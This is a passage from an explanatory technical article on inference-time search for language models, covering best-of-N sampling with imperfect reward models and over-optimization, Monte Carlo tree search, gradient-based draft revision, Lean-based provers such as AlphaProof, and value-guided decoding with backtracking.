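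A strict verifier can also do harm by rejecting correct work. When a coding agent made only one attempt at each software issue, filtering by a language model's verdict lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other attempt to replace a rejected one. Iyengar therefore recommends measuring the verifier's errors on a small labelled set before choosing how many samples to draw and how strictly to filter them. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice on new problems, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

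### When wrong answers get the highest scores

With a graded reward, accuracy can fall as N grows instead of levelling off, because best-of-N always returns the response with the top score. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to every correct response in our tree and 0 to every wrong one, except for a misleading 1% of all responses that are wrong but score 0.9, perhaps because they sound unusually confident. Best-of-N succeeds if it draws at least one correct response and no misleading ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.74^N. The middle column below shows what happens if the misleading responses only tie with the correct ones, as they would with a verifier that accepts or rejects.

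| N | Perfect reward | Misleading responses tie | Misleading responses score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The same 1% of responses lowers performance by 4 points in one case and eliminates nearly all of it in the other. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.018, so the problem would be hard to detect from an average over ordinary responses. A small KL divergence doesn't prevent the loss either, since the formula limits the divergence to at most 3.6 for N = 100.

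Optimizing a learned reward can make true performance worse, a problem researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton analyzed it in 2022, and later theory tries to predict when it happens. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest score among the correct responses and the highest among the wrong ones. With few samples, the top-scoring response tends to come from the group with the higher average score, but with many samples it comes from the group with more extreme high scores.

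If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread. The wrong side catches up at roughly

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

N* is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, but about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. The formula also ignores how rare correct responses are, so it gives only a rough estimate.

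Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' samples with six reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, and under these conditions accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. They also tested a stopping rule that fits two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which responses are correct, and stops once N passes the estimated N*. With the reward model most prone to hacking, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. Its weakness is that N* depends on extreme scores, which a curve fitted to a few dozen ordinary scores may describe badly.

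A failed search and a wrong reward call for opposite remedies. If none of the N responses is correct, the search has failed, and more samples or a better base model may help. If a correct response is present but the reward ranks a wrong one above it, better search makes matters worse. In the example, a perfect search over all responses would return a misleading one every time. If the wrong answer that the system returned scores higher than a known correct answer, the reward is at fault. The Pythia models' failure at programming was a failure of search. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually wrote a correct answer among its samples, but the selection methods failed to pick it.

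### A more cautious selection rule

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N can fall short of π*. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/N + √(Nε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on rare responses, a mean squared error of ε² under the base model can become Nε² among the responses best-of-N selects. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N loses about this much.

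Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives each response the probability

π_ref(y | x) × max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / β

where r̂ is the learned reward, β sets the degree of caution, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates λ from N samples, then goes through the samples, accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it accepts. A response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, so a slightly higher score can't outweigh a large difference in the base model's probabilities.

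In the example with misleading responses, β = 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.42. A misleading response then has 1.26 times the weight of a correct one, but correct responses are 25 times as common, so the rule succeeds 95% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't lower this figure, because N now affects only how accurately the method follows the formula. Success still depends on β, and is 74% at β = 0.3, 87% at β = 0.01 and 0 at β = 0.001. Weighted majority voting would also work here, because the misleading responses are too rare to win a vote.

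A KL penalty also limits over-optimization, but sampling from its optimal policy with this accept-or-reject method can take on the order of exp(1/β) samples, while the cautious rule takes about 1/β. For β = 0.1, that is roughly 22,000 samples compared with 10.

In experiments with Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N with 8,192 samples and the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the cautious rule did, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. The comparison favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N fixed at 8,192. Even so, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which their theory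 predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

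## Rollouts and tree search during decoding

Best-of-N finishes every response it starts, including those that went wrong early. A decoder can instead test its options while it writes and spend the rest of its budget on the promising ones. The simplest version estimates the Q-function directly:

1. At the current prefix, take the k most probable next tokens.
2. Sample m complete continuations after each one and compute their outcome rewards.
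3. Write the token whose continuations have the highest average reward, then repeat from the longer prefix.

This is one round of policy improvement, with some sampling error. In our worked tree, with k = 2 and m = 4, the decoder picks B as the first token 94% of the time.

### Tokens or steps

As with measuring the value at every token, the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the response length T, to about kmT²/2. With k = 5 candidate tokens at each step and m = 8 rollouts per candidate, a 1,000-token answer requires 20 million tokens, enough for 20,000 ordinary responses of that length. Most of that computation is wasted, because at most positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and the choice there can barely change the chance of success. An average of eight rollouts has a standard error of up to 0.18, which is too noisy to detect such small changes.

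Most methods therefore branch on longer units, such as sentences or lines. If the same answer consists of 20 steps of 50 tokens, testing five candidates per step with eight rollouts each takes about 400,000 tokens, a fiftieth as many as branching at every token. A step can also change the chance of success much more than a typical token can, so differences between candidates are easier to detect.

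The disadvantage of searching over multi-token steps is that a decoder can list every possible next token but not every possible 50-token step. It has to sample a few, and the search can't follow a good step that it didn't sample. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search to collect responses for training, compared steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find, and 256 tokens gave the best balance.

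Rollouts can also stop early if a reward model scores the partial response. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, give the total time for a search of this kind as roughly

t_p + (T/n) × N × (n t_d + 2t_c + t_r)

Here N is the number of continuations sampled per action, n is the number of tokens in an action and T is the number of tokens in the full response. The four times are for reading the prompt (t_p), writing a token (t_d), sending data between the two models (t_c) and scoring a continuation (t_r). Multiplying out the brackets shows that the writing time, N × T × t_d, doesn't depend on n, so longer actions reduce only the scoring and communication time. With N = 64 and T = 1,000, the model writes 64,000 tokens whatever the action length, but the number of scores falls from 64,000 with single-token actions to 1,280 with 50-token actions.

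Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by having the language model predict the reward itself, and they expand all branches of the same depth in parallel. With 64 continuations and four branches per node, they calculate that text would appear at about a third of the normal speed. The method reduces latency more than computation, because the hardware still computes every branch. Its answers beat those of greedy decoding in 79.7% of comparisons, but the prompts were general requests, not specifically reasoning problems.

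### When rollouts give no guidance

When the reward is 0 or 1 and the verifier is perfect, averaging the rewards of plain rollouts gives the decoder little help in choosing between candidates. Each rollout is a complete response, so the decoder can return the first correct one and stop. Until then, every average is 0, and the decoder can only compare candidates by their number of failures, since a branch with many failures is probably a poor one. The search therefore ends on easy prompts before the estimates are useful, while hard prompts may produce no correct rollouts to estimate from.

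Look-ahead is more useful when the reward is graded, or when a prefix can be evaluated before the response is finished, for example with a learned value function or a program that checks each step.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The plain method also gives every candidate the same number of rollouts, even after one starts to look hopeless. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was developed for Go to deal with this problem. Sylvain Gelly's MoGo and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone were two early programs to use Monte Carlo methods. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a player has about 35 possible moves in the middle of a chess game and about 200 in Go, too many for a program to explore them all several moves deep. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so choosing which candidates to explore matters even more.

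For text, each node of the search tree is a prefix and each branch is a token or step. One simulation has four parts:

1. **Selection.** Start at the prompt and repeatedly follow the branch with the highest selection score until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion.** Sample possible next steps from the language model and add them to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the value of the prefix, with a rollout or a learned value function. If the response is complete, use its reward.
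4. **Backup.** Add this value to the running average of every branch on the path, and increase their visit counts by one.

A common selection score is

Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value backed up through the branch so far, N(s, a) is the number of visits to it, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all branches at that prefix. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for steps that have high probability under the language model but few visits, and shrinks with each visit. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

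We can trace this in our worked tree with c = 1, assuming the evaluator returns the base model's exact chance of success, untried branches start with Q = 0, and ties go to the more probable token.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path followed | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A, W | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | B | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.86 | B, C | 1 |

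The search starts with A because the model gives it a higher probability, moves to B after A gives poor results, and finds a correct answer on the fourth simulation. Ordinary sampling also takes four attempts on average in this tree. In a longer response, though, each sampled attempt requires generating a complete answer, while a simulation with a good evaluator adds only one step.

The average at a node starts close to the base model's value and moves toward the optimal value V* as the search runs more simulations on the best branches. Zhang and colleagues instead back up the maximum over the branches. This follows the recursion for V* directly but is more likely to favor a branch whose value was overestimated.

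A game program must eventually make a move, and it usually chooses the most explored one, as *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes. A text decoder can return to any earlier prefix, so it doesn't have to commit to a continuation.

### Early methods and redundant branches

Two methods from 2023 brought tree search to language-model reasoning. In Tree of Thoughts, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, the model generates intermediate steps, called thoughts, and heuristic scores guide the search through them. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Wang and colleagues describe both as ways of approximating the Q-function in their Bellman equation during decoding.

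Such searches often explore the same idea many times. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran beam search on grade-school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B and represented the meaning of each continuation as a vector. Most pairs of continuations from the same prefix had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Similar candidate next steps also tended to lead to similar text, so a decoder can spot a redundant branch before exploring it.

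Their method measures the average difference between the candidates at each step. If it is small, the search keeps only the two candidates with the highest values and gives each of them two branches instead of four. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with the model's own confidence as the value function:

| Method | MATH500 | Tokens per problem | AIME 2024 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
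| Beam search | 86.7% | 10,100 | 33.3% | 33,600 |
| Beam search, adjusted budget | 85.0% | 7,500 | 40.0% | 24,500 |
| MCTS | 88.0% | 134,500 | 26.7% | 62,800 |
| MCTS, adjusted budget | 89.0% | 14,100 | 23.3% | 43,500 |

The 90% saving for MCTS on MATH500 mainly shows how wasteful the original search was. Beam search was nearly as accurate and used fewer tokens than either version of MCTS. The AIME differences are small, since 6.7 points is two problems out of 30. Sentences with similar vectors can also differ in important ways. When Llama-3.1-8B factored 1,092, it wrote a 7 in place of a 3, an error that would barely change a sentence's vector.

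### Gradient descent on a draft

Sampling and tree search find out how good a response is only by scoring it. A neural reward model can also provide a gradient, which indicates how the score would respond to small changes at every position. *∇-Reasoner* uses this gradient to revise a draft:

1. The model writes a complete draft from the current prefix, and the program stores the logits for every position.
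2. The program adjusts these logits by 20 steps of gradient descent.
3. It samples a new next token from the adjusted logits. If the token is the same as before, the program keeps it and moves on.
4. If the token is different, the model writes a new ending after it. The program accepts the new token only if the new draft has a higher reward than the old one.

The loss for step 2 is

−λ R(x, y) − log π_ref(y | x)

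The first term favors a high reward, and the second favors text with high probability under the base model. Because tokens are discrete, the program approximates the gradient with the straight-through estimator. It evaluates the draft using the top token at each position but computes the gradient as if each position held a mixture of tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient lets later tokens influence earlier ones, which ordinary decoding can't do.

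Wang and colleagues give the example of a house bought for $80,000, whose value rises by 150% after $50,000 of repairs. The model's draft calculated the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = 120,000. The method changed the multiplication sign to a plus sign, and one more correction produced 80,000 + 80,000 × 1.5 = 200,000, which gives the correct profit of $70,000.

Running this at every token would take hours for some prompts. The full version skips tokens where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which avoids 89% of the optimization steps. It also reuses the accepted draft and stops revising after eight drafts. A new draft replaces the old one only if it scores higher, so the final answer is the highest-scoring draft. The method is a form of best-of-8 in which each new draft starts with part of the current best one, followed by a token chosen using the gradient.

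New drafts in *∇-Reasoner* improve more often than independent samples. It accepted 60 to 71% of its new drafts, while in a series of eight independent samples, a new one beats all the earlier ones 34% of the time on average (counting the first as a success). Some of the difference may come from reusing the start of a good draft, which the comparison didn't test without the gradient.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B, where AMC is another high-school competition:

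| Method | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.8% | 33.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 57.8% | 42.4% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| RAP | 68.6% | 50.1% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 69.8% | 49.4% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 70.2% | 50.1% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| *∇-Reasoner* | 71.0% | 51.5% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| GRPO training | 70.8% | 52.8% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

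*∇-Reasoner* improves greatly on greedy decoding, but majority voting achieves nearly all of the same improvement. On MATH500, *∇-Reasoner* solved four more problems than best-of-8 in a single run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On AIME 2025, majority voting did better than *∇-Reasoner*, both with this model and with its instruction-tuned version. But across three models, *∇-Reasoner* had the highest score of any training-free method in eight of ten comparisons, so it may have a small real advantage.

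Wang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with added random noise can sample from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1/λ. The proof treats text as continuous, and their algorithm adds no noise during its 20 steps. Without noise, gradient descent moves toward a single response that is highly probable under that policy rather than sampling from it.

### Counting model calls

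Wang and colleagues report that *∇-Reasoner* needs up to 40.2% fewer model calls than majority voting or best-of-8. Each pass through the network counts as one call, so writing a 1,000-token draft takes 1,000 calls, while processing the whole draft in parallel to compute a gradient takes one.

The measure assumes that both kinds of pass take about the same time. This is reasonable when the hardware has spare capacity, since generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. On 83 AMC problems, *∇-Reasoner* performed about 26 times as many operations as best-of-8 but took 152.1 seconds to best-of-8's 136.1, in a simulation that replayed recorded runs in large batches on eight GPUs. With that many operations, best-of-N could draw about 200 samples. A busy service that already fills its chips with other users' requests would have little idle capacity for the gradient steps.

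The method also needs a reward model that provides gradients and shares the language model's vocabulary, so it can't use a program that runs unit tests or checks a proof.

### The case against tree search on open text

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a failed attempt at Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). DeepSeek's researchers prompted a model to tag its reasoning steps, used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to find answers, and trained both models on the results. They hoped to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero had done for board games.

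The researchers found that the space of possible texts was far larger than that of chess, and when they limited how far each node could be extended, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step, and without one the self-improvement cycle didn't keep improving the model. They accept that tree search can improve answers during decoding when a good value model is available, and they object mainly to using it for repeated self-improvement.

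Estimating values purely from rollouts, without a value model, is expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an MCTS experiment that did this, in which a single tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. The search also repeatedly abandoned promising prefixes, including some with an estimated value of 1. The researchers attribute this to the exploration bonus.

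The results for Tree of Thoughts and RAP in *∇-Reasoner* are weaker evidence against tree search because Wang and colleagues ran both methods with default settings. Both did worse than best-of-8 on MATH500 with Qwen-2.5-7B. With the instruction-tuned model, RAP beat best-of-8 on MATH500 by 80.2% to 77.8%, but it solved only 1.6% of AIME 2024, compared with 22.5% for best-of-8. A drop that large suggests that the default settings didn't suit the harder problems.

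### Search when a program checks every step

The case for tree search is stronger when the consequences of each step are explicit. The search method in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* uses MCTS to choose an action, carries it out and searches again from the new state. Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using this method often beat GPT-4o reasoning step by step in environments with known transitions and feedback during planning.

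Formal mathematics provides such an environment. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A user gives it a command called a tactic, and Lean either rejects the tactic or shows what remains to be proved. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches over these tactics. Its 3-billion-parameter network, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search uses a version of the selection score above.

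Lean removes several difficulties of searching through ordinary text:

- The search discards invalid tactics immediately, so a mistake in the logic can't survive for another 40 lines.
- Tactics that lead to the same remaining goals become one branch, unlike different wordings of the same argument.
- Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the optimal value is minus the number of steps left. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this distinguishes a useful step from one that merely leaves a proof possible.

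Some tactics split a goal into parts that must all be proved. AlphaProof gives such a node the value of its hardest part. The search favors that part by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the selection score, because work on the other parts would be wasted if the hardest one turned out to be impossible. The search also samples more tactics at prefixes it visits often, and it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt without committing to any step.

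More search helped, but slowly. The table shows the share of problems solved, with computation measured on Google's TPU chips:

| Computation per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer added 10 to 12 percentage points. The last two rows also include training on variants of the problem to be solved. AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The network's quality also mattered a great deal. After its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

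*Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar Lean prover, which combines MCTS with a learned value function and can use an informal proof as a guide.

### From searching tactics to revising proofs

Other provers write a complete proof and then repair it using Lean's error messages. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), these whole-proof methods dominated the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, in early 2026. The two methods can overlap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a branch can be anything from a single tactic to an outline of a whole proof, and search is meant to help smaller models that get stuck on their first approach.

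Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested both kinds of method on open research problems. In the basic version of their system, AlphaProof Nexus, independent agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro write a proof, read Lean's error messages and revise it. The full version can also send unfinished parts to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared collection of partial proofs. Since Lean only reports whether a proof is complete, a cheaper model ranks the partial ones, and the system uses a formula related to the one in MCTS to choose which to develop next.

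The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. In an example run on one of them, AlphaProof proved all but one of the parts it received. The agent then split the remaining part into three smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved.

The basic version later solved the same nine problems without the more elaborate search, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. The test doesn't show which version would solve more problems overall, because it included only problems the full version had already solved. Ranking partial proofs remained difficult. In failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues often found that a highly ranked proof had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words.

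*LeanMarathon* (2026) gives another example of agents outperforming a system built around tree search, in this case Aristotle. The agents translated two research papers into complete Lean proofs. Given the same material, Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours on one paper and more than 24 on the other without proving the central arguments of either. Two papers are a small sample, and the comparison comes from LeanMarathon's own developers.

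Aarhus University, where one of the AlphaProof Nexus researchers works, says the strongest current systems for research mathematics are typically agents built on frontier language models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. These agents still search, but mostly over whole attempts, outlines and lemmas, while the language model chooses the individual tokens. None of these accounts establish whether the general-purpose models of late 2026 use tree search to answer ordinary prompts.

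## Learned value functions that steer decoding

A decoder that relies on rollouts generates thousands of tokens to judge one choice and then discards them. A learned value function moves that work into training. It is a network that reads a prefix and predicts the final reward in one pass, and the decoder uses this prediction instead of averaging rollouts. Testing five candidates at each of 1,000 positions took 20 million tokens with eight rollouts per candidate, but it takes only 5,000 evaluations with a value network.

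### Two training targets

The simplest recipe samples complete responses from the base model, scores them, and trains a network V_θ to predict the final reward from every prefix. For one response, the loss is

Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − R(x, y))²

All prefixes of a response have the same target, but the average loss is still smallest when each prediction equals V^π(s), which is 0.6 after B in our worked tree. A response of T tokens provides T training examples, because the text after each prefix is a rollout from that prefix. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on all these prefixes, rather than one per response, raised the accuracy of a guided Llama 3.1 8B from 64.5% to 67.4% on held-out competition problems.

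The alternative is bootstrapping, which takes its target from the Bellman recursion for V^π. At an unfinished prefix, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* trains the network toward its own average prediction one token later,

Σ_a π_ref(a | s) V_θ(sa)

and uses the reward itself only for complete responses. Once the network knows that BC earns 1 and BW earns 0, the target for B is exactly 0.6, without the noise of individual outcomes. The training text can also come from another source, because the target already averages over the base model's next tokens. However, the target is only as good as the network's current predictions, and errors at long prefixes spread to shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping because it is often unstable with deep networks.

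*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) rejects giving every token the same target and requires only that the aggregate prediction along a response match the reward. This constraint seems too loose. If the aggregate is an average, predictions of 0.6 for B, 1.4 for BC and −0.6 for BW fit the tree perfectly, and so do predictions of 0, 2 and 0. The data then don't determine the value of B at all, so any benefit must come from how the network generalizes.

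### The steering rule

To steer, the decoder multiplies each token's base probability by a factor that grows with its estimated Q-value, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q̂(s, a) / β)

A smaller β gives the value network more influence. The base model's weights never change.

In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) used nearly the same rule before large language models existed. They added a multiple of a learned value to each token's log-probability and searched for high-scoring text. One of their networks predicted how many words remained in a reply. When they forced a dialogue model to answer "come on pollyanna let's go" in 20 tokens, ordinary beam search repeated "go", while the guided search produced a full sentence about going home and getting ice cream.

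Some reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, train a value network alongside the policy and normally discard it afterwards. In 2023, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues kept this network and used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* then derived a rule for steering decoding with a value function from a KL-penalized objective. It also proposed a blockwise version, which samples K blocks of M tokens each, keeps the block with the highest value and repeats. The blockwise version matched the rewards of best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller, but those rewards measured qualities such as length and helpfulness, not correct reasoning.

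### Which Q-function should the network learn?

Controlled decoding uses Q^π of the base model, which is easy to estimate by sampling from that model. But Q^π gives the expected reward when the base model writes the rest of the response. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty uses soft Q-values instead.

With graded rewards, steering by the base model's values can give very different results from the soft optimum. In the version of our tree where BC earns 0.8, so that AC is the best response, the base model's values are 0.1 for A and 0.48 for B. At β = 0.05, steering by these values starts with B 99.9% of the time and earns about 0.8, whereas the soft optimum starts with B only 4% of the time and earns 0.99.

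*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates the optimal Q-value using a model already trained on the target reward, for example with DPO. This aligned model generates one continuation for each of the ten most probable next tokens, and the continuation's reward serves as the token's Q-value. The estimate improves with the strength of the alignment. In the tree with the 0.8 reward, the best policy at β = 0.5 has values of 0.45 after A and 0.71 after B, so a decoder that uses these values still prefers B. At β = 0.1, the values are 1.00 and 0.80, and the decoder correctly prefers A.

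Their theorem has the same dependence. It bounds the shortfall from the best possible reward by β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the base model, minus a nonnegative term. For our tree, the first term is 0.27 at β = 0.1 but 1.33 at β = 0.5, which is more than the largest possible shortfall.

If the available model was trained on a different reward, the method weights each of the model's continuations by how much more probable it would be under the target reward. These weights grow exponentially with the difference between the two rewards. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 changes a weight by a factor of 148, so an estimate from a single continuation can be very poor.

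GPT-4 judged that the method won or tied 65 to 67% of comparisons with controlled decoding and 70 to 77% of comparisons with the aligned model alone. The comparisons used general chat prompts, and controlled decoding was approximated without a trained value network. The method specifies which Q to use but still relies on rollouts, and ten continuations per token add up to about 5 million tokens for a 1,000-token answer.

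Zhou and colleagues learn something else, the whole distribution of rewards that the base model earns from a prefix. The soft Q-value then follows exactly:

Q_β(s, a) = β log E[exp(R / β)]

where the expectation is over that distribution. After A, the network would learn "1 with probability 0.1", and after B, "0.8 with probability 0.6". The average loses the fact that A can lead to a higher reward, but the distribution keeps it. The same network also works for any β. During training, the steered policy writes the first part of each response and the base model finishes it, so the network learns about prefixes that the steered decoder will actually reach.

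| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Steered by Q^π | Steered by Q♯ | KL with Q^π | KL with Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. The value networks had 1 billion parameters, and one of this size also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.1%. The accuracy advantage over Q^π is small (1.4 points on MATH500, or seven problems), but the policy stays much closer to the base model.

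We should expect this pattern with right-or-wrong answers. The reward distribution is then a single number, the chance of success, which is also Q^π. Both methods can use the same network, and they differ mainly in how they turn its output into a multiplier. The table shows how strongly each rule favors the better of two equally probable tokens at β = 0.1:

| Chances of success | Steering by Q^π | Soft optimum |
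|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 1.1 times | 9.6 times |

Steering by Q^π shifts the model's probabilities strongly where it would probably succeed anyway and very little where it rarely succeeds. In the original tree at β = 0.1, steering by Q^π and the soft optimum both almost always succeed, but the KL divergence is 1.65 for Q^π and 1.38 for the soft optimum. For reasoning tasks, the two rules differ mostly in the formula applied to Q^π, so a developer who has trained a network on Q^π can switch to the soft optimum without retraining it.

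### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and what the score means depends on the training labels. Math-Shepherd's labels give the fraction of rollouts from each step that reached the correct answer, so a network trained on them estimates V^π after the step, where π is the policy that generated the rollouts. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a language model judged whether each step was correct, as human annotators had done for an earlier dataset, so the score estimates the step's correctness.

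A step's correctness can differ from its value, which is the chance that the model reaches the right answer from there. A step that restates the problem is correct but leaves that chance unchanged. Writing 7 × 8 = 54 is incorrect, but it hardly lowers the value if the model nearly always corrects the mistake later. A decoder that selects steps for correctness may therefore keep choosing correct steps that make no progress. Correctness is the better guide for checking a finished proof, because a high chance of reaching the right answer doesn't make an argument valid.

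*Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes between verifiers that reject sound steps, which can make a system give up unnecessarily, and verifiers that accept faulty ones, which can lead to wrong answers.

### How small errors compound

A value network can be accurate at every prefix and still steer badly over a long response. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a decoder that samples each token in proportion to π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa), which is the optimal rule for 0/1 rewards and a very weak penalty if V̂ is exact. The probability of a complete response is then a product of terms like this:

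π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa) / Σ_b π_ref(b | s) V̂(sb)

If V̂ satisfies the Bellman recursion, the denominator is V̂(s), which cancels the numerator of the previous term, so only the estimates for the prompt and the finished response remain. If V̂ violates the recursion, each prefix leaves a factor slightly different from 1, and these factors multiply. Training a network by regression does not guarantee that it satisfies the recursion.

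Suppose, as in one of their examples, that a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no *c*. The value network is exact except that it overestimates by 10% after every *a*. The decoder should write *a* and *b* equally often, but it writes *a* 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance between the correct distribution over responses and the decoder's, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is about 0.19 for responses of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

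Every response in this example is still correct, so the error only distorts the mix of answers. In the other example, the decoder loses reward because the network's estimates, though correct, arrive one token late. Every candidate therefore gets the same estimate, which gives the decoder no guidance. The optimal policy earns an average reward of 0.73, while the steered decoder earns 0.50, the same as the base model. Something similar could happen in a derivation if a mistake only becomes apparent on the next line.

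Stronger steering amplifies errors in the verifier's score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies a response's probability by the score raised to the power α. If the logarithm of the score is off by up to 0.1, the response's weight is off by up to 11% at α = 1 and by a factor of up to 2.7 at α = 10. The paper therefore treats α as a measure of how much to trust the verifier.

### Correcting errors by deleting tokens

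In the late-estimate example, the network does recognize a bad token, but only after the decoder has written it. Rohatgi and colleagues use this information by letting the decoder go back. Their method, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From prefix s, apart from random pauses, it chooses among these moves:

- Add token a, with weight π_ref(a | s) V̂(sa).
- Delete the last token, with weight V̂(s).

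Suppose in our original tree the network estimates the value of A as 0.6 instead of 0.1, but is otherwise exact. Without backtracking, the decoder starts with A 70% of the time and then always writes C, because the finished response AW has value 0. It returns AC 70% of the time instead of the correct 28%. With VGB, the weights at A are 0.1 for adding C and 0.6 for deleting A, so the walk goes back six times out of seven. In the long run, AC makes up exactly 28% of the complete responses the walk visits.

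The result is exact because the walk moves from s to sa as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the base probability of sa times V̂(sa). For a complete response, V̂ is the true reward, so a wrong estimate for a partial response changes only how often the walk visits partial responses. The experiments used a faster version that stops at the first complete response. In our tree, this version would return AC 40% of the time, which corrects most of the error.

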